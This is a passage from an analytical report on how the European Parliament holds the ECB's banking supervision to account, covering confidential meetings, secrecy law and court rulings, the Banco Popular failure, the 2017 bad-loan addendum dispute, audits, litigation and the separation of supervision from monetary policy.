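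An ECB official at the 2018 workshop cited the private talks before hearings as one of several ways to exchange confidential information with Parliament. This probably overstates what the talks allow. Professional secrecy depends on who receives the information and whether the law allows them to have it, and meeting in private changes neither. The Chair can be franker in private about weaknesses across the banking sector, or about how supervisors think, but still needs a legal basis to reveal what the ECB knows about a named bank.

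### Special confidential meetings

Article 20(8) of the SSM Regulation provides such a basis, at least in part. If Parliament needs confidential information to exercise its powers under EU law, ECON's Chair can request a special meeting with the Chair of the Supervisory Board. The request must be in writing and give reasons, and the two sides then agree on a date.

Only ECON's Chair and Vice-Chairs may attend the closed meetings for Parliament, with two staff. The Chair of the Supervisory Board may also bring two staff, and the Board's other ECB members or senior supervisors may join if both sides agree. Nobody may take minutes, record the discussion or make a statement to the press. For every meeting, each participant signs a solemn declaration not to reveal the content to any third person.

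With four Vice-Chairs, that means five MEPs. "Any third person" presumably includes the rest of ECON, so the five could not share what they learned with the colleagues on whose behalf they had asked. According to the summary of its position on the draft law, Parliament originally asked for the Chair to provide confidential information to the whole of ECON in a closed session.

Even these five MEPs are not guaranteed to see a bank's file. Under the 2013 agreement, the ECB shares confidential information at these meetings only "within the limit set by Union law", and other secrecy rules may restrict what the Chair can disclose. The ECB could agree to a meeting and still decline to answer the question that led to it.

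Parliament did not use this right in the first years of the SSM. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2017), published with the European Commission's first review of the system, states that "No confidential meeting has been held so far". A year later, the ECB official at the workshop said the formal confidential discussions had still not been used.

It is less clear whether any special meetings have taken place since. The 12 closed-door meetings between 2019 and 2024 were with the working group, which is three times as large as the group allowed into a special meeting. Dreher and colleagues report no special meetings in those years, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because they exclude closed-door meetings from their assessment. A special meeting could also have taken place without anyone announcing it, because press statements are banned.

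Parliament's restraint is understandable, because MEPs who attend a closed meeting must keep quiet afterwards about matters they could otherwise keep asking awkward questions about, based on press reports. The working group also gives more MEPs regular access to the Chair, with fewer formalities.

### What professional secrecy forbids

The EU's main rules on professional secrecy in banking supervision are in Articles 53 to 62 of Directive 2013/36/EU. They apply to everyone who works or has worked for a supervisory authority, so a retired ECB inspector still cannot write about a bank's confidential problems.

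Except in cases covered by criminal law, supervisors may disclose confidential information only in summary or aggregate form that doesn't identify individual banks. Even an average can sometimes reveal confidential information. If a country has two large banks and the ECB publishes the average of a confidential figure for both, each bank can use its own figure to work out the other's. An average for twenty banks reveals much less about any one of them, but it is also less useful to an MEP who wants to know about a particular bank.

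The directive also lets supervisors share information with certain authorities, which must protect it. Under Article 59(2), as the European Commission notes, a supervisor may disclose information to a national parliamentary inquiry committee that has a mandate under national law to investigate supervisory authorities. A Spanish or Portuguese inquiry committee may therefore have a clearer way to obtain a bank's file than ECON has in its ordinary work. The European Parliament can set up its own inquiries, which the ECB must assist, but Parliament must keep what it learns secret.

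The Commission accepted similar limits in its own review of the SSM. It signed a memorandum on confidentiality with the ECB before receiving non-public documents, did not ask for data on individual banks, and worked with anonymised samples. It could therefore examine the ECB's procedures but not judge whether the ECB had handled a particular bank well.

Article 53 loosens these rules slightly when a bank is bankrupt or a court or authority is compulsorily winding it up (closing it and selling what it owns). Confidential information may then be disclosed in civil or commercial proceedings, unless it concerns third parties involved in attempts to rescue the bank.

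Under the 2013 agreement, the ECB is to disclose "non-confidential information" about a bank after its winding-up, once the restrictions on that information no longer apply. This is nearly circular, since the ECB promises to release information that secrecy no longer covers. The clause is still of some use, because it commits the ECB to publishing the information without waiting for a request. But it sets no date and makes nothing public that was secret before.

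### The case for secrecy and its cost

The most familiar argument for secrecy is the risk of a bank run. A bank lends out most of the money customers deposit, so it cannot repay all its customers at once. If they learn that supervisors worry the bank may not have enough cash, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure the supervisors were trying to prevent.

Secrecy also encourages banks to be candid with their supervisors. Supervisors depend on banks to tell them about bad loans and weak controls, often before anyone else could discover them. Supervisors can order a bank to hand over documents, but it is much harder to make a manager volunteer a concern. Nouy wrote in 2017 that confidentiality was "essential for an open supervisory dialogue".

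The third argument concerns competition. A supervisor's file may contain a bank's business plans, its largest customers and the prices it hopes to get for its assets. Rivals could use this information, and investors who received it early could profit at the expense of others.

These arguments are good reasons for confidentiality while a bank is still open, but they lose force at different times. The danger of a run ends when the bank has failed or someone has bought it. Commercial secrets lose value as they age. The candour argument lasts longest, because managers at other banks will notice what supervisors reveal about a failed one. It is the hardest to test, since nobody can easily count the warnings that managers would have given supervisors under different rules.

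Maricut-Akbik cites research by Gandrud and Hallerberg which found that European supervisors traditionally disclose much less data than American ones. This suggests that some of Europe's secrecy is a choice, but it does not show that supervisors could safely publish everything, since American supervisors also keep their ratings of individual banks confidential.

The main objection to confidential oversight is that overseers cannot persuade anyone with information they are not allowed to disclose. A special confidential meeting might help MEPs judge what the ECB did, but it makes it harder for them to impose any consequences based on that judgement.

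Suppose ECON's Chair learns in such a meeting that the ECB, against its own inspectors' advice, gave a weak bank an extra year to raise capital. If she thinks this was a serious mistake, she can tell the Chair of the Supervisory Board, but she cannot explain the decision to her committee, mention it in a resolution or use it to argue for a change in the law. Even a precise question at the next hearing might reveal what she had heard, so she may end up less able to criticise the ECB than before the meeting.

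The public also has to trust that the conversation was serious. Maricut-Akbik notes that closed oversight makes people suspect there is something to hide, and asks how outsiders can be sure it works. If MEPs missed an obvious problem in a closed meeting, they would never have to explain why.

Private oversight may still have some effect. A Chair who expects five well-briefed MEPs to ask about a decision has a reason to prepare a defence, and might notice a weakness while doing so. But this only works if the meetings happen, and Parliament did not ask for one in the SSM's first four years.

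Nicolaides (2022), in *Accountability of the ECB's supervisory activities*, proposes that Parliament have outside experts audit the ECB's supervision in confidence. He argues that outsiders cannot judge whether complex regulatory decisions are sound without seeing confidential information, and that the ECB's supervision lacks both a performance benchmark and expert review.

Such experts could publish a conclusion without the facts behind it, for example that supervisors had waited too long in three of the ten cases examined. MEPs could quote that finding and demand an explanation, but they would have to trust the experts' judgement. Parliament would also need to find people who know banking well but do not depend on banks or supervisors for work. The ECB might resist too, as it did when the EU's auditors asked for some of its files. Even so, the proposal deals with the problem better than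 more special meetings would, because it gives MEPs findings they can use in public.

### What the courts have decided

Members of the public, including MEPs, can also request documents under the ECB's own access rules. The ECB must refuse if disclosure would harm certain public or private interests. A document obtained this way is more useful to an MEP in a debate than the same facts heard in a special meeting, because the MEP can show it to others. How much people can obtain depends largely on what counts as confidential.

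The leading case is *Baumeister* (C-15/16), which the Court of Justice decided in June 2018. Ewald Baumeister had lost money with Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm that had defrauded its customers. BaFin, the German supervisor, refused to release some of the documents he requested about the firm.

The Court held that information in a supervisor's file is confidential only if it is not already public and its disclosure would be likely to harm the interests of the person who provided it, the interests of third parties, or the proper functioning of supervision. The authority must judge this by the circumstances when it examines the request, so a document that was rightly confidential may no longer be so several years later.

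The Court also held that business secrets normally lose their protection after five years. A firm that wants to keep older information secret must show that the information is still essential to its own commercial position or someone else's. This presumption does not cover information that is confidential for other reasons, such as protecting the supervisor's methods.

Under *Baumeister*, the competition argument for secrecy normally expires after five years, while the argument that disclosure would harm supervision has no fixed time limit. The ruling concerned the secrecy rules for investment firms, which closely resemble those for banks but are in a different directive. The Court also accepted that national law may protect a supervisor's whole file, including the parts that are not confidential under EU law.

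In September 2018 the Court applied the banking directive itself in *Buccioni* (C-594/16). Enzo Buccioni, who had recovered only part of his deposit from an Italian bank in compulsory liquidation, wanted documents from the Banca d'Italia to help him decide whether to sue. The Court held that a supervisor may disclose confidential information to someone who needs it for a lawsuit of this kind, even before the lawsuit begins. The applicant must specify the planned case and give precise and consistent evidence that the information is relevant to it. The supervisor or a court must then weigh the applicant's interest against the reasons for secrecy. This helps people who have lost money, but an MEP who wants to know whether supervision failed usually has no such claim to bring.

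The ECB's Governing Council has stronger protection from disclosure. Espírito Santo Financial (Portugal), a company linked to a Portuguese bank that collapsed in 2014, asked for details of the Council's decisions on central bank credit to that bank. In December 2019 the Court of Justice ruled (C-442/18 P) that the ECB could keep the outcome of the Council's deliberations secret without showing that disclosure would cause specific harm, because the ECB's Statute makes the Council's proceedings confidential. The case concerned central banking, but the Governing Council also formally adopts supervisory decisions. MEPs therefore have a better chance of learning about such a decision from the Supervisory Board than from the Governing Council.

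### What Parliament could know about Banco Popular

In the first half of 2017, customers of Banco Popular, which the ECB supervised directly, withdrew so much money that the bank could no longer be sure of paying its debts. On 6 June the ECB declared it failing or likely to fail. By the next morning, the Single Resolution Board had arranged its sale to Banco Santander, a larger Spanish bank, for one euro. Popular's shareholders and some of its bondholders lost their entire investment.

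Before Popular failed, MEPs could read its accounts, its 2016 stress test results and a growing number of newspaper reports about its problems. The record of proceedings could not add much, because the ECB had to prevent readers from identifying the bank. On a quarterly schedule, the record of a spring meeting might also have reached ECON after the failure.

ECON's leaders could have asked for a special meeting that spring, and press reports had given them reason to. They might have learned there how worried the supervisors were. But they could not have told anyone or ordered the ECB to act, and a leak about the meeting could have made the run worse.

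Parliament had no useful role on the night of the sale. A special meeting requires a written request and an agreed date, which takes too long when a bank has only hours left. Earlier notice would also have risked leaks without giving MEPs any decision to make. The case for secrecy is strongest here, and little accountability is lost if MEPs can examine the decision properly later.

They had their first chance on 19 June, when Nouy appeared before ECON. Amtenbrink and Markakis recount that Parliament's staff had prepared a briefing from public information, with a timeline of the failure and comments on earlier supervisory assessments. Maricut-Akbik counts the hearing among the three most heated in the period she studied. MEPs knew what the ECB had decided and that Popular had run short of cash, but not what supervisors had told the bank in the months before or whether stronger action could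 have saved it.

The ECB later published its assessment that Popular was failing, with the confidential parts removed. The assessment helped to explain the decision of 6 June, but it is much less helpful for judging how well the ECB had supervised the bank over the previous two and a half years, because it describes the bank's condition on a single day.

A special meeting would have suited that question. The bank had been sold, so a run was no longer a risk, and the failure was important enough to justify a request. Yet the Commission said four months after the sale that no confidential meeting had taken place, and the ECB official's remark came sixteen months after the sale. If the failure of a large bank did not persuade ECON's leaders to use this right, they probably saw little value in it.

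The rules on disclosure after a winding-up were also little help, because Popular was never wound up. Santander bought it as a working business and later absorbed it, so neither the promise in the 2013 agreement nor the exception for compulsory liquidation that was central to *Buccioni* clearly applies. Santander also now owned some of Popular's commercial secrets and had its own reasons to protect them.

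If the five-year presumption in *Baumeister* applies to banks in the same way, most of Popular's business secrets from before the sale had lost their protection by June 2022, though the ECB could still withhold documents whose release would harm supervision. By then Nouy had been out of office for more than three years, and the 2019 elections had replaced the Parliament that questioned her about Popular.

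## What can happen when overseers disagree with the supervisor

If MEPs question the Chair and conclude that the ECB is handling a problem badly, they can vote to say so. But Parliament has almost no sanctions it can use alone to penalise the ECB or force it to act differently. It cannot cut the supervisors' budget, because fees charged to banks fund their work, and it cannot remove the Chair unless the ECB proposes the removal. MEPs who want more than a public judgement usually need help from governments, auditors or courts.

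### The yearly resolution and the ECB's reply

Parliament passes a resolution on the banking union every year. One MEP drafts it, other members of ECON propose amendments, and the committee votes before the text goes to the full Parliament. The ECB's supervisors publish a written reply voluntarily, since the 2013 agreement requires neither the resolution nor the reply.

Part of the May 2025 resolution dealt with the euro area banks that still had businesses in Russia three years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In an early version, supervisors were asked to "assist" these banks in leaving. A December 2024 amendment, listed by Parltrack, changed "assist" to "ensure". In the final version, the European Parliament's *Report on Banking Union* (2025), ECON called on supervisors to "ensure that those banks push ahead with exiting the Russian market swiftly". The full Parliament adopted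 the resolution on 8 May by 345 votes to 135, with 62 abstentions.

ECB Banking Supervision replied in its *Feedback on the input provided by the European Parliament* (2025). It said that euro area banks' direct exposure to Russia had fallen by 64 per cent between the start of the war and the end of 2024. Some banks had left, and the ECB had asked others to speed up and to report regularly on their progress. It also explained the limits of its role, saying that banks must comply with sanctions, national governments must identify breaches, and the ECB acts only on grounds of risk.

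MEPs got a figure and a reason, but the reply mentions nothing that the ECB did because Parliament had asked. It also describes Parliament as stressing the authorities' role in "facilitating" an exit, which is closer to "assist" than to "ensure". The verb matters because the ECB is independent. A supervisor may order a bank to shrink a risky business, but ordering a bank out of a country because MEPs wanted it to leave would come close to taking instructions from them.

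The ECB's reply groups its comments by theme, so a reader who wants to know whether it ignored a request must compare the reply with Parliament's resolution line by line. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Banking Union*, which responds to the same resolution, instead refers to Parliament's paragraphs by number.

The European Parliament passed its next resolution on 30 April 2026 by 376 votes to 187, with 17 abstentions. Nearly all the centre-right, Socialist and Green members who voted were in favour, while the three groups to the right of the European People's Party cast no votes for it. The votes against were not all judgements on the ECB, because the resolution also supports a common European scheme to insure bank deposits, which is reason enough for some MEPs to vote no.

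In the text itself, the European Parliament says nothing about the accountability rules. It repeats its wish for gender-balanced shortlists and cites Buch's 2025 hearings among its background material, but it makes no request about hearings, the record of proceedings or access to confidential information. It addresses most of its requests to the Commission, including one to review "equivalence decisions", in which the EU accepts that another country's banking rules are as good as its own. ECB Banking Supervision answered, in almost the same words as the year before, that these decisions are the Commission's responsibility and that any revision would need careful assessment.

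The ECB does make one useful promise in its 2026 reply. It is simplifying how it supervises banks, says it will measure whether its supervision is effective, and plans to include indicators of the reforms' progress in future annual reports. MEPs have long lacked a way to measure supervision. They could use such indicators to check, for example, whether the ECB is making decisions faster, but not whether those decisions are good.

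### Inquiries and new laws

Parliament's strongest fact-finding tool is a committee of inquiry. Under Article 226 of the treaty, a quarter of MEPs can request one to investigate alleged breaches of EU law or maladministration in applying it. The ECB must assist such a committee, and under the 2013 agreement it must cooperate with Parliament's other investigations into supervision on the same terms.

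The secrecy rules still apply to information given to an inquiry. According to the European Parliament and European Central Bank, everyone who receives it must keep it as confidential as a supervisor would, and Parliament may not divulge anything that the ECB's rules on access to documents protect. A committee could read a failed bank's file and still have to leave the most important facts out of its report.

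Article 226 also bars an inquiry from examining facts that are before a court. When a large bank fails, shareholders who lost money often sue, as Banco Popular's did, and such cases can last for years. An inquiry may therefore have to wait until most of the people involved have left their posts. In the SSM's first ten years, Parliament set up no committee of inquiry into the ECB's supervision. Such a committee could publish its findings but could not punish anyone.

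A new law has more force. Parliament and the Council legislate jointly on most banking rules, and the ECB must apply what they adopt even if it advised against it. But only the Commission can formally propose a law, and enough governments must agree to it. Because a law sets rules for banks in general, MEPs who think the ECB has been too lenient with one bank cannot correct that decision by legislating.

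Parliament has much less power when it wants to change the SSM Regulation, because the Council decides unanimously and only has to consult Parliament. The treaty article, which Fromage and Ibrido quote in *Democratic Accountability and Parliamentary Oversight over the ECB* (2017), also requires the Council to consult the ECB. Parliament therefore has the same formal role as the body it oversees: each gives an opinion. Even a government whose banks the ECB does not supervise can block a change.

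### The dispute over bad loans

The 2017 dispute over how quickly banks should cover their losses on bad loans tested several of these tools at once. When a borrower stops paying, the bank should set money aside for the expected loss. This lowers its profits and can lower its capital, so the bank has a reason to wait and hope that the borrower recovers. After the financial crisis many banks waited for years, and supervisors worried that these banks looked healthier than they were.

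On 4 October 2017 the ECB published a draft addendum to its guidance on these loans. It set deadlines for banks to cover loans that turned bad from 1 January 2018. According to BeBeez, an Italian financial news site, banks were to cover a loan in full after two years if it was unsecured, meaning it had no property or other asset behind it that the bank could sell. *Urgent need for action on bad loans*, by the Green MEP Sven Giegold, explained that the longest deadline was seven years and that exemptions were possible case by case.

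Suppose a company stops repaying an unsecured loan of €10 million. Its bank expects to get €4 million back, so it sets aside €6 million. Under the draft, the bank would have to cover the other €4 million within two years, even if it still expected the company to repay it.

Antonio Tajani, the President of the European Parliament, wrote to the ECB about the draft on 9 October. Draghi (2017) replied two days later that the Governing Council had approved a public consultation on a text prepared by the Supervisory Board. Danièle Nouy (2017), who was accountable for supervision as the Board's Chair, replied separately on 13 October.

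The legal question was whether the ECB was supervising or making law. EU banking law distinguishes between requirements for all banks, which the legislators set, and extra requirements that a supervisor can impose on one bank after examining its risks. Parliament's legal service thought the addendum belonged to the first kind. It advised that the ECB had no competence to adopt the addendum, which "defines mandatory legal rules of a general purpose", as quoted in FIRSTonline's *EU on Npl*. If every bank had to meet the same deadlines, the ECB was not really judging each bank's situation.

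When Nouy appeared before ECON on 9 November, she told MEPs that the addendum would fall "within the supervisory mandate and powers of the ECB". Agence Europe's *In face of criticism, Danièle Nouy admits that addendum to ECB's guidelines* (2017) reports that she also conceded at the hearing that the wording "could be better". That concession was about the drafting, not about the ECB's power to adopt the text.

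The final addendum appeared on 15 March 2018. The ECB had replaced the word "backstop" in the title with "supervisory expectations" (ECB, 2018). The deadlines had become a starting point for talks between the ECB and each bank. Agence Europe's *ECB's revised addendum setting prudential expectations for new non-performing loans published* (2018) described the document as non-binding and set out the new timetable.

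The Commission had proposed a law on the same subject the day before, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in April 2019. The table compares the three texts.

| | ECB draft, October 2017 | Final addendum, March 2018 | EU law, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | A "backstop", which Parliament's lawyers read as mandatory | Non-binding expectations | Binding |
| Banks covered | Those the ECB supervises directly | Those the ECB supervises directly | All banks in the EU |
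| Loans covered | Those turning bad from 1 January 2018 | Those turning bad from 1 April 2018 | Those made from 26 April 2019 |
| Unsecured loans fully covered after | Two years | Two years | Three years |
| Secured loans fully covered after | Up to seven years | Seven years, starting in stages after three | Seven or nine years, depending on the security |

The ECB gave way on the addendum's legal status and its starting date, but it kept the two-year and seven-year limits. A bank could argue for more time on its own loans, and the ECB would have to consider the argument before asking for more capital. Sharon Donnery (2018), the Irish central banker who presented the final text, contrasted it with the Commission's proposal, which would bind every bank in the EU. Parliament's lawyers had drawn a similar distinction.

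### Whether Parliament changed the ECB's mind

The timing suggests that Parliament's pressure had an effect, since Nouy made her concession on the day MEPs confronted her. In a letter to ECON's chairman, Roberto Gualtieri, on 6 December, the ECB (2017) mentioned MEPs' feedback and Parliament's legal advice, alongside the consultation responses, as input for the final text.

The Council of the European Union's *Contribution of the Legal Service* (2017) notes that a committee of government officials discussed the matter on 8 November, the day before Nouy's hearing. The Council's lawyers gave their own opinion on 23 November. They too found that the ECB had exceeded its mandate, according to Agence Europe's *Council agrees with European Parliament that the ECB has exceeded its mandate* (2017).

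Banks were also lobbying. On 14 November, Vice-Chair Sabine Lautenschläger tried to reassure a conference of bankers in Frankfurt, according to Agence Europe's *ECB provides more reassurances about its draft addendum to guidelines* (2017). The ECB's *Feedback statement* (2018) records eleven consultation responses from banking associations, six from individual banks and two from the EU's legislators. The ECB (2018) attributed the changes to the comments received in the consultation, without singling out Parliament.

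Parliament probably made the ECB take the legal objection seriously sooner, but the ECB might well have softened the addendum anyway. Once two legal services had said that the ECB was exceeding its powers, any bank that disliked a decision based on the addendum had an argument to use in court. The MEPs' case was strong partly because judges might have agreed with it.

MEPs were also defending their own powers. They objected that the ECB was making law, which is their job, and they had expert advice and a shared interest on that question. They might not be as effective if they thought the ECB was too slow to deal with a weak bank, because they would be disputing a judgement about confidential facts, which their lawyers could not settle.

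Their success also suited the banks, which wanted softer rules. Parliamentary attention can help counter the industry's influence on a supervisor, but in this case it reinforced that influence. Tajani and Gualtieri were both from Italy, whose banks held a large share of the euro area's bad loans. That does not make the legal argument wrong, and the Council's lawyers had no need to please Italian banks. Still, Giegold complained that the legal dispute distracted from the core problem, the bad loans themselves.

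The law of 2019 led the ECB to change its deadlines, which five months of letters, hearings and legal opinions had not done. Parliament and the Council asked the ECB for its opinion on the law but made the decision themselves. They allowed more time for unsecured loans than the ECB had. In August 2019 the ECB changed its own expectations to match, and left most new loans to the law. Parliament could not claim this result for itself, because finance ministers had asked the Commission to consider such a rule in July 2017, before the dispute began.

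### What the auditors can examine

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, can see more of the ECB's files than MEPs can, but its remit is narrower at the ECB than at most EU bodies. Under Article 27.2 of the ECB's Statute, it may examine only the "operational efficiency of the management of the ECB". Article 20(7) of the SSM Regulation requires it to take the ECB's supervisory tasks into account in that examination.

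The ECB and the European Court of Auditors disagreed for years about what the auditors' mandate covers. Suppose the ECB takes ten months to tell a weak bank to raise more capital. The auditors are clearly allowed to ask whether the supervisors had enough staff and followed their own timetable. If they ask whether the amount of capital was right, the ECB can object that they are second-guessing a supervisory decision. But the auditors cannot easily tell whether a procedure works without seeing what it produced in real cases.

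In their first report on the SSM, in 2016, the auditors complained that the ECB had withheld much of the information they needed. The problem came up again in their January 2018 report on how the ECB deals with banks in crisis. They could read the ECB's written procedures, but the ECB did not give them enough evidence of its decisions to judge whether its crisis management was efficient in practice.

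Parliament took the auditors' side, and in October 2019 the ECB and the auditors signed a memorandum of understanding on sharing information about supervision, including confidential information about banks. The memorandum settled how the auditors would get access to files, which had been the more immediate obstacle, but it did not change the Statute, which still limits what they can review.

Better access allowed the auditors to examine, in a May 2023 report, how the ECB supervised credit risk, the danger that borrowers will not repay. They used a sample of banks with many bad loans. According to the report's title, the ECB had "stepped up its efforts" but "more is needed". The main criticism was that the ECB had not fully used its powers. Some banks had managed their credit risk badly for a long time, and the ECB had not taken tough enough action. It also did not consistently set higher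 capital requirements for banks that faced higher risks.

MEPs can seldom reach a finding like this alone, because it rests on files they cannot see. It concerns whether supervision works, and they can quote it in public. But the auditors cannot compel the ECB to act on it, so its effect depends on whether somebody follows it up. Parliament's 2026 resolution lists the report among the documents it takes into account, but none of its 32 numbered paragraphs discusses the auditors' findings.

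### Reviews and court cases

Unlike MEPs and auditors, a court can annul an ECB decision. The bank that receives the decision can challenge it, as can anyone else it affects directly and individually. Before going to court, they can ask the Administrative Board of Review for a non-binding opinion. The Board checks whether the decision complies with the SSM Regulation but respects the ECB's discretion.

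Landeskreditbank, a German public bank, did not want the ECB to supervise it directly, so it challenged the ECB's decision before the Board of Review and then in court. The Board found the decision lawful in November 2014, and the bank also lost in court.

Parliament cannot take a case to the Board of Review, but it can ask the Court of Justice to annul an ECB act that exceeds the ECB's powers. Unlike most private parties, it does not need to show that the act affects it. The treaty requires a case to be brought within two months and does not allow challenges to recommendations or opinions. That exclusion probably ruled out a case over the final addendum, because the ECB had made the text non-binding. The change met the lawyers' objection but also made the addendum harder to challenge, although a bank could still contest a decision that applied it.

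The most recent large case concerned Russia, the subject of Parliament's May 2025 resolution. Parliament was asking for something the ECB had already been working on for two years. In April 2023 the ECB formally warned UniCredit, one of Italy's largest banks, about its Russian business, and a year later it demanded cuts. These dates come from *Η UniCredit απέσυρε την έφεση στο ΔΕΕ κατά του αιτήματος της ΕΚΤ* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Greek news site Sofokleous10.

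UniCredit challenged the ECB's order in the General Court, which hears such cases first (T-324/24), and asked it to suspend the order until it ruled on the case. MLex's *UniCredit loses bid for interim measures over ECB prudential requirements* (2024) reported that the court refused in November to suspend the order, which had applied since June 2024. Spezzati and O’Donnell's *EU court dismisses UniCredit claim over Russia in initial win for ECB* reported that the judges said the ECB had thoroughly assessed the legal position, including the risks created by Russian law.

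UniCredit withdrew its case on 30 January 2026, saying it had reduced its Russian operations to meet the ECB's requirements. The Russian unit had halved its loans to €600 million in 2025, yet its net profit rose from €577 million to €814 million. The ECB had got the reduction in risk it wanted, but the bank had not left Russia, although MEPs wanted it to.

The judges never ruled on whether the order was lawful, but the case made public what the ECB had demanded of a particular bank and when. The ECB's reply to Parliament on the same subject had not named any bank.

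Banks sometimes win court challenges against the ECB. In July 2018 the General Court annulled the ECB's refusals to let six French banks exclude certain state-guaranteed savings when calculating their size relative to their capital. The ECB then had to decide again, taking the ruling into account, because a court can find that a supervisor reasoned badly but does not set a bank's requirements itself.

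The French banks and UniCredit both wanted gentler treatment, as nearly all banks that sue do. Most criticism that the ECB is too soft, such as the auditors' in 2023, comes from bodies that can publish it but cannot overturn the ECB's decisions.

### Reforms and the reviews due every three years

Parliament had a natural occasion to reconsider this in October 2024, when a briefing by Sabol and Sangers summarised the studies ECON had commissioned for the SSM's tenth anniversary and presented proposals for reform. It seems to have made little use of the studies or the briefing. ECON's next report on the banking union cites an American research institute's paper on the banking union's first ten years, but not ECON's own studies. The 2026 resolution, eighteen months after the briefing, does not ask for any change to the accountability rules.

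A reform's chances depend largely on who has to agree to it. ECON could hold more single-topic hearings, as Maricut-Akbik suggests, and the ECB could publish the benchmarks she proposes, without anyone else's agreement. The confidential audits by outside experts that Nicolaides proposes would need the ECB's cooperation and perhaps a change to the secrecy rules, on which Parliament legislates jointly with the Council. Admitting all of ECON's members to the special confidential meetings would be harder still, because it would require amending the SSM Regulation.

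Changes to the 2013 agreement lie somewhere in between, because only Parliament and the ECB have to agree to them. The two institutions could discuss changes when they assess how the agreement works in practice, which its final provisions say they "shall" do every three years. That schedule would have meant reviews in about 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2025.

Neither institution appears to have published such a review. ECON's 2025 report and the 2026 resolution don't list one, though both list many documents, including the ECB's annual reports and its replies to earlier resolutions. The two sides may have discussed the agreement privately, since the clause does not require them to publish anything, but if they did, outsiders cannot tell what they concluded. The text has not changed since they signed it in November 2013.

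The ECB has little reason to reopen an agreement it accepted under pressure, and Parliament no longer has a banking law to hold back as it did then. Parliament's next good opportunity will probably come towards the end of 2028, when the ECB needs its approval for a new Chair and a new Vice-Chair. MEPs could ask for the overdue review before they vote.

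## Separating supervision from the bank's other work

MEPs who want to question the ECB about a decision need to know which of its jobs the decision belongs to, because the Chair of the Supervisory Board answers questions about a bank's capital and the President answers questions about interest rates. Article 25 of the SSM Regulation separates banking supervision from monetary policy inside the ECB. But some decisions involve both, and some of the ECB's work, such as running a payment system, is neither.

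### What Article 25 separates

When it supervises banks, the ECB may pursue only the aims of the SSM Regulation, mainly safe banks and a stable financial system. Under Article 25, which Better Regulation reproduces, supervision must "neither interfere with, nor be determined by" monetary policy. The ECB may not, for example, let banks hold less capital just because it wants them to lend more and push up inflation.

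The supervisors have their own departments and report to the Chair of the Supervisory Board. The Regulation's preamble links this to accountability, since separate staff should ensure that the stronger oversight rules cover all supervisory work. The supervisors and the bank's other staff also got separate buildings. In 2014, as the ECB prepared to move to new premises in the east of Frankfurt, Agence Europe reported that the supervisors would stay in the financial district. The Governing Council, which handles both supervision and the bank's other work, must hold separate meetings with separate agendas for each.

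In a decision of September 2014, the ECB set conditions for sharing confidential information between the two sides. The side asking must show that it needs the information. The Executive Board must approve before either side shares its own assessments, its policy advice or figures that identify a bank. In an emergency, each side must share without delay any information relevant to the other's work.

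MEPs depend largely on the ECB's own account of how well the separation works. The annual report has a section on it, and the European Parliament and the ECB agreed that the supervisors' code of conduct must also cover it. ECON can ask in writing how the ECB applies the code. An outsider can fairly easily check an organisation chart or a meeting calendar, but not whether a supervisor softened a draft after talking to a colleague who works on monetary policy.

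### One council for both jobs

The separation does not extend to the Governing Council, which has to adopt supervisory decisions because, as Fromage notes, the treaties give the Supervisory Board no power to do so. The same governors therefore set interest rates at one meeting and adopt supervisory decisions at another. The meetings have separate agendas, but a governor who has read that a large bank is in trouble will still know it when the Council next votes on rates.

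Other people work on both supervision and monetary policy. The Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board belongs to the Executive Board and so votes on monetary policy. Article 25 applies to the ECB, not to the national central banks, many of which supervise banks themselves. In Spain and Ireland, for instance, the central bank's governor sits on the Governing Council while a senior colleague sits on the Supervisory Board.

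Nika (2020), in *The ECB's Independence and the Principle of Separation*, finds that the SSM Regulation makes the ECB highly independent as a supervisor, but argues that the present legal framework poses risks to its overall independence. To separate supervision fully from the ECB's other work, governments would have to change the treaty or move supervision to another institution.

The Regulation instead provides a procedure for disputes. Suppose the Supervisory Board proposes to close a bank, and the Governing Council objects because the closure would disrupt the markets through which it carries out monetary policy. According to the rules reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, a national supervisor who disagrees with the objection has five working days to ask the Supervisory Board to request mediation. The mediation panel has one member from each participating country, drawn from the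 Governing Council or the Supervisory Board. It decides by simple majority. Its chair can call a vote, and must do so if three members ask.

The ECB describes the panel as a means of ensuring separation, but it is a modest one. Its members come from the two bodies that disagree, and its opinion binds neither. Only national supervisors, not the bank or Parliament, can start the process.

When the Governing Council objects to a draft decision, the President must tell ECON's Chair why, which makes the objection more useful to MEPs than the mediation. However, the Governing Council can influence a decision without objecting, because supervisors who expect an objection may change the draft before they submit it. The President then has nothing to report.

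### Conflicting aims and shared facts

The usual argument for separation is that a central bank with two jobs may do one of them badly to make the other easier. Higher interest rates reduce the value of bonds that banks already own and make it harder for some borrowers to repay. A central bank that also supervises those banks may hesitate to raise rates, even if it needs to do so to control inflation. It may also be slow to admit that a bank is failing, because people who stop trusting it as a supervisor may stop trusting it to control inflation too.

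The argument against separating the two jobs is that both need the same facts. Monetary policy works largely through banks, and supervisors are often the first to learn that banks are short of cash or have become unwilling to lend. Without this information, central bankers may misjudge the effect of their decisions. A strict barrier would also make the ECB collect some information twice.

These arguments are partly compatible, since the first is about aims and the second is about facts. The ECB's rules reflect this by letting each side get information from the other while pursuing its own aims. But knowing a fact can change how people weigh their aims. If governors learn that a rate rise would probably cause three banks to fail, a rule about agendas can't make them ignore it.

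### Emergency lending to a weak bank

Central banks routinely lend to commercial banks in return for collateral (assets that the central bank can sell if the borrower does not repay). A bank that has run out of the usual collateral can ask its national central bank for emergency liquidity assistance, which the national central bank provides at its own risk. Under Article 14.4 of the ECB's Statute, the Governing Council can, by a two-thirds majority, block a loan that would interfere with the tasks of the system of central banks.

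Such loans are for banks that are solvent but temporarily short of cash. Under rules the ECB published in 2017, a bank counts as solvent if its reported capital meets the EU's minimum ratios, including 4.5 per cent for the best-quality capital. A bank below the minimums can still qualify if it has a credible prospect of meeting them again within about six months.

Suppose a bank has €1.2 billion of this capital and €20 billion of assets, adjusted for risk. Its ratio is 6 per cent, so it seems eligible. But supervisors who have just inspected its loans think the loans are worth €400 million less than the bank claims. If the supervisors are right, the bank's capital is €800 million and its ratio is about 4 per cent, which is below the minimum.

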